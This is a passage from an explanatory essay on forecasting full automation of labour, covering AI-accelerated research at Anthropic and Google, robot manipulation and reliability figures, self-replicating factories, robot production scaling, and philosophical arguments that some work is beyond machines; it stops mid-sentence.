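The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

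Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the old pace, and AI is responsible for 80% of any acceleration. At METR's main figure of 1.9, the work would take 2.3 years. At 1.4 it would take 3 years, and at 1.1 it would take 3.7. This calculation leaves out further acceleration, which would widen the differences.

Outsiders can't check the 80% either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that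 "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. His reason for the redactions is plausible, but they leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to multiply each researcher's labour to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She notes that progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI hardly affects, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so AI would have to multiply that labour by between 4 and 9. The easy discoveries would also run out sooner, which brings her estimate to about 10.

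Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But her result depends on the square root, which assumes that labour counts for half. If it counted for a third, the range would be 8 to 27 before any allowance for harder discoveries. The staff's figure comes from informal polls, and METR had itself criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

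The evidence from Google is thinner. Naam points out that Google's data on its internal use of AI show agents completing far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. These data don't measure how fast the company's models are improving.

Google's leaders have nevertheless described a speed-up. The newsletter post *2027: When AI Starts Building Smarter AI* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI helping to build its successors. Two weeks later, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months.

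These remarks and Naam's data can both be right, because help with many short tasks could still speed up a laboratory's work. But executives have a reason to emphasize their company's progress, so their public remarks are much weaker evidence than a measured index.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain enough to move the forecast by a year or more. If a second laboratory found a similar acceleration on a public index, that would support the 2027 date more than another extrapolation from Anthropic's data would.

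### What a superhuman AI researcher would leave undone

A superhuman AI researcher would automate one occupation. The group's more demanding milestone, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI, covers virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI system could reach it without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house. In that case, people would still have to build its chips and run its power plants. The forecast is therefore not an estimate of when all labor will be automated, and it doesn't contradict the surveyed researchers who put full automation of labor near the end of the century.

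Some forecasters expect the remaining steps to follow quickly because AI would design the robots. They may be right, but that claim needs a separate estimate of how fast people and machines can build factories, mines and robots, and none of the dates in the group's table includes one. The condition that there is no deliberate slowdown could also fail. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading laboratories to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If they act on it, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive well after 2027 even if Lifland and colleagues were right about the technology.

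## What would producing physical goods without people require?

To produce goods without people, machines would have to handle objects about as well as workers do, since software that can plan a rewiring job perfectly still can't pull cable through a wall. They would also have to work for days without help, and other machines would have to build them, repair them and make their parts.

### What robots can do in 2026

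Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence on 14 tasks. It considers only autonomous robots, which perceive their surroundings and act with nobody controlling them. Most industrial robots, such as an arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames, don't qualify because they follow a script.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |
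| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Working in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severely limited even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

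Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. But the job is simple, and Amazon can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Nobody can rearrange every kitchen that way, and most of the household demonstrations gave no evidence that the robot could cope with unfamiliar rooms or objects. The main exceptions came from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose model folded 50 new items of laundry in a home it had not seen before.

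The task in the review most like an electrician's work is connecting cables inside a computer case, and no robot had attempted the whole task. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. Still, the sockets are easy to reach, whereas an electrician often has to feed cable through a space they can't see into.

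Robots have improved since February. In November, Google DeepMind reported a pilot trial of its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in a humanoid robot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and packed them into trays in the order each car needed. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), it succeeded 96% of the time and corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

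That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose AI models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

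*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put robots' failure rate on household tasks at roughly 88%. The gap between that rate and the 39% in another test may be due more to the tests than to the robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how an earlier Astra model briefly topped a robotics benchmark of 42 tasks because it did so well on those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, and could have lost first place if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that required them. An average score therefore gives little idea of how close robots are to doing physical work in general. The kinds of tasks they fail at are more consistent, and mostly involve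 work with the hands.

### Why handling objects has lagged behind reasoning

Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28, separates planning from movement fairly cleanly. It consists of 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories, chosen using the O\*NET catalogue. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the jobs when models could move a pair of free-floating grippers and a camera anywhere. When the models had to control a simulated robot with two arms and ordinary joints, none of the nine completed a single job.

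Part of the difficulty is physical contact with objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, as Rivière and Denain point out, but it can't reach for a glass that inaccurately. Once it touches something, it also has to manage force and slipping. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Much of the gap is probably because a new bulb has to be aligned with the socket's thread, while an installed one already is.

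Robots can do some tasks that seem to require a sense of touch without having one. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who devised the Robot Olympics explains that he expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations. The company's robots succeeded on only about 52% of attempts across the Olympics' deliberately hard household challenges, so touch may still matter for reliability.

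However, collecting demonstrations takes a lot of work. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of how people use their hands. To teach a robot a new task, a person usually operates it by remote control hundreds of times while it records the movements. DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version of the task, the success rate was 40% after 3,000 demonstrations.

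Companies are trying to get more from each demonstration by training a general model on many robots and tasks before adapting it to one. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with specialists trained on single tasks, and it did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. The comparison used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Simulation also helps. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind used a language model to generate thousands of simulated scenes from a single real one.

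Training in simulation can miss conditions its designers didn't anticipate. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface but had trouble on one extremely high-friction carpet, and the staff responded by buying many carpets. An office or a building site contains many such surprises, and somebody has to discover each one unless the robot can generalize.

General-purpose models might eventually supply that ability. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra choosing exact gripper positions itself instead of handing the movements to a specialized model, though Astra paused for seconds between moves. The robotics group Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of AI processing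 per attempt. After the group changed the software but not the model, it succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes and a cost of about $13 per attempt. Four minutes is still slow for this task, but the fourfold speedup suggests that some of the delay can be removed without a better model.

### How often can a step fail?

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time drops or misplaces something once in every 25 attempts. If the Mercedes figure applies to individual brackets, all ten in a tray would be right about two-thirds of the time. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, added that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different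 tasks.

Suppose a robot performs one operation every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. If each operation succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of a shift without a failure is r⁹⁶⁰. A production line of 20 such robots performs 19,200 operations in the same shift.

| Success rate per operation | Failures per shift, one robot | Chance of no failure, one robot | Failures per shift, line of 20 | Chance of no failure, line of 20 |
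|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 38 | Practically zero | 768 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 9.6 | 0.006% | 192 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 1 | 38% | 19 | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 91% | 1.9 | 15% |

For the line to have a 90% chance of completing a shift without a failure, each operation could fail only about once in 180,000 attempts. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 halvings. The language models that Mertens and colleagues tested on written tasks took between two and three years to halve their failure rate. At that pace, the improvement would take about 17 years. Nobody has established that robots follow the same trend, and they may well improve faster in a factory designed around them.

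The table is too strict in one important respect, because many failures don't stop a line. DYNA Robotics ran a napkin-folding robot for 24 hours without human intervention. It folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, so about five came out badly. The formula above gives only a 0.6% chance of 850 successes in a row, but the robot didn't need an unbroken run, because it could still fold the next napkin after a bad one. Noticing and correcting nine out of ten mistakes also improves reliability as much as making a tenth as many. Anyone assessing a claim about unattended work should therefore ask how often a person had to step in and what happened to the faulty products.

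Failures also cluster. A robot might work for a week without trouble and then fail fifty times in a row on a batch of bent brackets, so the line would have more shifts with no failures than the table implies, and some shifts with many.

A person nearby makes all of this much easier. At 99.9%, the line of 20 needs help 19 times a shift. If each problem takes two minutes to fix, they take less than 40 minutes in total, so one attendant could look after a dozen lines. The factory would be almost fully automated, and its owner would have little reason to pay for the engineering that full automation requires to eliminate the attendant.

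### What people still do in automated factories

Manufacturers call a plant that can run with nobody on the floor "lights-out". Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to assemble other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, and has let the line run unattended for up to 30 days at a time. On a smaller scale, machine shops often leave computer-controlled lathes to cut parts unattended overnight.

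A factory that runs unattended at night usually depends on work that people did during the day. They load the raw material, change worn tools, set up the machines for new products and repair whatever broke. They also design the product and the production line. A count of unattended hours leaves out this work, so a factory can run unattended for a month and still depend on its staff.

Warehouse and cleaning robots also rely on people for part of the work. Vulcan calls for a person when it meets an item it can't handle. Stretch, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into position first. Loki Robotics ran eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though many unusual situations required a remote operator.

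Repair may be the hardest of these jobs to automate, because every breakdown can be different. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly flexed out of position. Someone had to trace this intermittent fault to a tiny movement on a circuit board, which is much like an electrician's work in an old building.

Factories that make humanoid robots also need many people. Agility planned 500 staff for a factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year, or 20 per worker each year. Larger factories would probably make more robots per worker. But final assembly is only the last stage, and the suppliers of the motors, bearings and chips have their own workers.

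### Can a factory make another factory?

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine can in principle build a complete copy of itself. His design uses one description of the machine in two ways. A constructor follows the description as instructions to build a new machine. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it and attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. Because the description is copied separately, it doesn't have to include a plan of itself, which would need to contain another plan, and so on forever.

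His detailed design existed only in a cellular automaton, an abstract grid whose cells change state according to fixed rules. The design proved that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it didn't address any of the engineering problems, such as refining ore or replacing worn bearings.

A 1980 summer study by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education described a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil, make parts and assemble a second factory (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The seed would weigh 100 tons and copy itself in about a year. If every factory kept copying itself at that rate, together they would weigh about 100,000 tons after ten years.

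These figures are design targets more than forecasts. Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the team assumed 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum mass of a factory that can copy itself, which might be much lower or higher. Estimates of replication speed also varied widely. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop that year whose participants thought a machine shop on the Moon could reproduce itself, a processing plant and an electromagnetic launcher in 90 days.

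How much of itself the factory could make depends on the kind of closure. For materials, the NASA team argued that lunar soil could plausibly supply enough of every element the factory needed. For parts, they conceded that a rigorous demonstration would require listing every screw, spring and washer in the seed and proving that the factory could make each one, and they had no such list. For instructions, they considered letting workers on Earth operate the machines remotely, or even having people live in the factory. Either option would let the factory multiply while people still did some of the work. Freitas (1981) wrote that existing automation technology made it feasible to design such a factory, but 45 years later nobody has built one that copies itself from raw materials, on the Moon or on Earth.

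Other designs accepted incomplete closure from the start. In one space factory plan, reproduced by the National Space Society, about 90% of the finished product by weight would come from lunar material. Earth would supply the rest, which consisted of substances nobody had found on the Moon and components too difficult to make in space. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes sending as little as 12 tons of equipment to the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate the equipment remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its own parts until it reached full closure.

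### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose the NASA factory could make 96% of itself by weight and had to import the rest. The first copy would need 4 tons of imports. After ten doublings, the imports would total about 4,100 tons, and the yearly requirement would still be doubling. If suppliers could send only M tons a year, and the factories made a share c of their own weight, the weight of new factories could never exceed

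M / (1 − c)

a year. With c at 96%, this is 25 times the weight of the imports, however many factories already exist. Growth stops being exponential as soon as the imports run out.

Measuring closure by weight also overstates how self-sufficient a system is. The chips in a robot weigh almost nothing, so a system that made everything except chips could reach more than 99% closure and still be unable to produce a working robot. To make the chips, it would need extremely pure silicon, lithography machines and all the suppliers of those machines.

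Closure is easier on Earth in one way, because the world economy as a whole already makes everything it uses. Machines would only have to replace human work, but they would have to do so in thousands of places, and the supply chain still depends on people if even one essential supplier needs them. A robot factory without staff would therefore be weaker evidence of full automation than it seems, because its machines might contain bearings from a plant where a technician still adjusts the grinders by hand.

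Industry on Earth also doesn't have to fit into 100 tons. Engineers can automate existing chip plants and mines in place, at their current size, and improve them one at a time. The 1980 study is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate existing industry, though it remains useful for listing what full closure has to include.

### How fast could robot production grow?

If someone built a robot that could do most manual work, factories would still have to produce it in large numbers. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that would take. It assumes that ordinary engineers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly leaves out help from the robots.

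| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly robot vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The trend for humanoids is the least trustworthy in the table. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. A capable robot would change demand completely, so Denain and Rivière looked at earlier demand shocks. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. On that basis, output of well-established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

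A company can build a new factory in China in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, but a new site takes at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

Most components would be easy to supply. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 robots even if all of them went into humanoids. The world makes enough cameras and batteries for many times that number. This is another case of the closure problem, with reducers as the missing few per cent, but it is fairly mild because making them doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking and Chinese firms are already expanding.

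Denain and Rivière then supposed that demand for humanoids takes off at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people working in them.

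If there are a billion full-time manual jobs and each needs one robot, building enough robots at a constant 10 million a year would take a century. One robot per job is reasonable if the robot works around the clock at about a third of human speed. If output reached 10 million in 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would make the billionth robot in 2036, or in 2038 if output doubled every 16 months. These dates ignore robots that wear out, and they depend on a very capable robot existing by 2027, which the evidence on manipulation makes unlikely.

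### When machines do the building

Growth could be faster once robots build the factories too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that if AI did all cognitive work and robots did all physical work, robots and their factories could double about once a year even with current physical technology. They expected the doubling time to shorten as the technology improved.

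We can check this roughly against ordinary economic figures. A rich country's buildings and equipment are worth about three years of its output. If machines did all the work and all their output went into more machines, the stock would grow by a third each year, less perhaps 5% for wear, and double in two and a half to three years. To double in one year, machines would have to produce roughly their own value in new machines every year, about three times what the average machine or building produces today relative to its value.

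An industrial base might be able to double quickly, because much of the existing stock is houses and roads, which don't make machines, and many factories stand idle at night. But even at the best Chinese pace, a new factory takes at least six months to build, so a factory that had to replace itself within a year would have only about six months to operate. A doubling time of one to three years seems reasonable for an industrial base that uses known methods. Much shorter times would require building methods that nobody has demonstrated.

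Both estimates assume that machines have already replaced every worker. They describe how quickly an automated economy could expand, but not when it could start.

### What limits feasibility, and what limits only adoption?

Poor manipulation and unreliability limit technical feasibility. If nobody knows how to build a machine that can rewire an old house, a higher production rate doesn't help. Slowness is more of an economic problem. A robot that takes three times as long as a person can still finish the job, and it may be worth buying if it works at night and is cheap enough.

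A shortage of reducers or factories delays adoption but would not delay full automation of labor (FAOL), which depends only on whether someone could build the machines. The shortage matters more if the milestone requires machines to do all the work at once, because a world with half a million robots and a billion manual jobs would not have reached it, even if the robots were excellent.

Closure matters most for the strictest reading, an economy that could continue without people. Under this reading, the date depends on the last part of the supply chain to be automated. If 99% of the supply chain were automated by 2040 but the last lithography supplier not until 2060, full closure would come in 2060, although most people would probably have considered production automated long before.

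The LEAP panel's forecast for driverless cars suggests how fast its members think robots can spread once they work. It implies that the cars' share of American ride-hailing trips will double every six to eight months between late 2024 and 2027, which is faster than Denain and Rivière expect for most robots even after a surge in demand. But the forecast is about navigation, the easiest kind of physical work for robots, so it doesn't show that the panel is optimistic about robots with hands.

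The panel's roughly 40% chance of non-physical AGI by 2050 is more useful for forecasting when all production could be automated. It is an approximate ceiling on the chance of full automation by then, since full automation also needs capable robots. The ceiling is only approximate because the panel's standard for office work is higher than production strictly requires. Someone who accepts the 40% also has to estimate how likely robots are to be ready by 2050 if non-physical AGI arrives by then. If that estimate is 70%, the chance of both is 28%. The estimate should be higher than a forecast based on robotics alone, because an AI that could do any office job could also do most of a robotics engineer's job. It would still have to run a gripper a million times, or simulate it very well, to learn how it wears after a million cycles.

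## Is any kind of work beyond machines in principle?

Most forecasters discussed so far assume that machines could eventually do every kind of work, and disagree mainly about when. The usual argument for this is that human workers are physical systems, so other physical systems could do the same work. But several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that machines will never have some human abilities.

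### The argument from human workers

The argument has four premises:

1. People, with the machines they already have, do all the work that production now requires.
2. People are physical systems.
3. Whatever one physical system can do, a system that somebody builds could also do.
4. Research continues for as long as it takes.

If all four hold, only the timing of full automation is in doubt. The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened a 1963 anthology with a weaker version of this argument, which *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes. They saw no reason, "None whatever", to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence, because nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle.

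The first premise is true almost by definition. Someone who believes a non-physical soul guides what people do would reject the second, but few of the critics below rely on that belief.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because the Sun is a physical system and nobody could build another one. A human worker seems more feasible to replicate. The body weighs about 70 kilograms and runs on roughly 100 watts, so neither size nor energy rules out an artificial equivalent. But that equivalent might have to be much like a living body, grown from cells, which few people would call a machine. To conclude that a digital computer with robot arms could do the work, we also have to assume that a computer can calculate whatever the brain does closely enough.

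The fourth premise assumes that researchers will find a workable design if they keep looking. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, object to this assumption, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

Even if the argument is sound, it gives no date, because none of its premises includes a rate of progress. The nearest thing to an upper limit on the date comes from evolution, which produced human workers using about 10⁴¹ operations, by Cotra's estimate. If the largest budget buys 10²⁶ operations, that number must double about 50 times to match evolution. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets would achieve this in 55 years at 0.9 doublings a year, or in 111 years at half that pace. This leaves out the computation needed to simulate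 the environment in which animals evolved, which could be far larger.

The argument doesn't show what such machines would cost either. A brain uses about 20 watts, so intelligence can be cheap to run, but the first machine able to rewire an old house might cost $81 or $81,000 an hour. The survey milestones require machines to be cheaper than people, and no premise about physical systems shows that they will be.

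### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In the 1960s RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that the programs could solve certain kinds of problem but had given no insight into intelligence itself. Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that a digital computer can't. They stay vaguely aware of things at the edge of their attention, they tell what is essential from what is accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity.

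Dreyfus's best example of ambiguity is "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible. But judging some of those things requires knowing which pieces are in danger. A programmer must therefore accept either a crude definition or a circular one. He thought human players avoid this problem by making the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

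Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how far a digital computer could go with them, which makes his argument unusually easy to check.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His expectation in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Already achieved |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable | Achieved |
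| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics with no general decision procedure | Programmable only to a small extent | Computers beat a world chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016, and a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
| Informal activities | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognizing distorted patterns | Impossible for a digital computer | Digital computers now do all three, though with mistakes |

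Dreyfus was wrong to think that progress on the last two kinds would need computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. In chess, even the old approach succeeded. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 with very fast search and a scoring formula that its engineers had largely tuned by hand. It looked so many moves ahead that its definition of danger could stay fairly crude.

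For translation and pattern recognition, Dreyfus was closer to the truth. Rules written by hand never worked well, and the breakthroughs came from neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later contrasted these two schools of AI, one built on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning. Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written rules, but he was wrong that digital computers couldn't do these tasks, since the neural networks run on them.

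Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperform people in games, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. These were the four areas in which Dreyfus saw AI stagnating. The judgment was generous about translation, and AI's results in mathematics this year make the exception for problem solving look much weaker.

Dreyfus's later work concentrated on how to tell which facts are relevant. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes someone betting on a horse race. Usually the horse's age, jockey and past results are enough, but it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Since almost any fact can become relevant, a programmer can't list the relevant ones in advance. Storing descriptions of typical situations doesn't help, because the program then needs a way to recognize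 which situation it is in, and another to decide which facts matter for recognizing it.

By 2007 his objection was mainly practical. He accepted that a digital computer might model how the brain picks out what matters, and was interested in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's attempt to model this. But he thought the program would also need a detailed model of a body very like ours, since things matter to us because of our bodies, needs and culture. He saw no chance that supercomputers with such models would be built.

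Language models are evidence against this requirement. They have no body, but if a user mentions the jockey's quarrel, a good model can usually work out why it matters to the bet. They have learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe what matters to them. This doesn't show that a machine at the racecourse could notice the quarrel for itself. Robots' poor record in unfamiliar homes fits Dreyfus's view, but the shortage of training data for robots would explain it equally well.

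### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a face without being able to explain how. The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had replaced. Conventional programming requires someone to state every step of a task. Clerks and assembly workers often follow steps that a programmer can write down, but nobody can fully explain how to crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph.

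Autor described two ways around this barrier, which he didn't consider permanent. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as manufacturers do when they move house wiring from the building site to a factory. They can also let a machine learn from examples, so that nobody has to state the rules. Autor doubted how far learning would go, since a system might handle typical cases well and still miss important exceptions.

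Machine learning has since shown that Polanyi's paradox limits automation by hand-written rules, not automation in general. Language models write persuasive paragraphs, even though their engineers can't state the rules for doing so any better than a human writer can. Cracking eggs is harder to learn because robots have much less training data than language models do. Autor's worry about exceptions is still valid, especially where a rare mistake has serious consequences, but it concerns reliability, which engineers can measure and improve.

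### Does Gödel's theorem set a limit?

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal systems of mathematics have a limit. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, he showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. If F could prove G, then G would be false, but Gödel's construction ensures that a consistent system cannot prove G if G is false. So F can't prove G, which means G is true.

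The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows no machine is equivalent to a human mind. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system F. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that a certain sentence G is true, while the machine can't prove it. This holds for any machine, so Lucas concluded that the person must be more than a machine.

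The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the person knows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, the person would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system as complicated as a human mind. Lucas answered that anyone who presents a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, since a system that contradicts itself can prove anything. But people and language models both contradict themselves fairly often without coming to believe everything, so neither behaves like the kind of system the theorem describes.

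The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably involving quantum gravity. If he is right, the second premise of the argument from human workers still holds, but the step to digital computers fails. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes Penrose's view as a claim that human thought is uncomputable, though he notes that Penrose allows that thought may be a kind of computation that an ordinary computer can't perform. Neuroscientists could in principle find such a process, but they haven't established that one exists.

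Even if Lucas were right about Gödel's theorem, very little work would be beyond machines. A computer can list all possible proofs from a fixed set of axioms, starting with the shortest, so in principle it will find every proof that mathematicians can find from those axioms. In practice, the list is far too long to search this way. Formal proofs found with AI are evidence against the claim that Gödel's theorem prevents machines from doing original mathematics, but not against Lucas or Penrose, whose argument allows machines to produce formal proofs.

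### Do engineers need a model of the brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that intelligence is physical but argue that nobody can reproduce it on a computer. They describe the brain as a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing, so its past behaviour is not representative of its future behaviour. In their view, mathematicians can't write equations that predict such a system well, and a neural network can't learn them from samples either. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it can't match human intelligence.

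The argument is strongest as a warning about prediction. Nobody will forecast exactly what a particular electrician will think at a given moment, but an employer who wants a house wired doesn't need that forecast. An apprentice can learn the trade without a mathematical model of the master's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that the apprentice already has a human brain, but chess computers beat every human player without one.

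Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that complexity could make it impossible to explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. This argument has the same gap as the previous one, because being unable to explain the mind might not prevent anyone from building a capable machine. Engineers already build neural networks whose workings they can't explain.

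Landgrebe and Smith also apply their argument to the work itself. They argue that conversations, markets and sick patients are complex systems too, so a machine trained on old examples might fail when conditions change. They predicted that machines would never master human conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a particular character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The prediction has therefore failed in its simplest form, though a defender of Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably object that five minutes is short and demand months of conversation with someone whose circumstances change.

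### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Unlike the other critics, van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist. But they claim that nobody could find it in a realistic time by learning from human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She draws perfect examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

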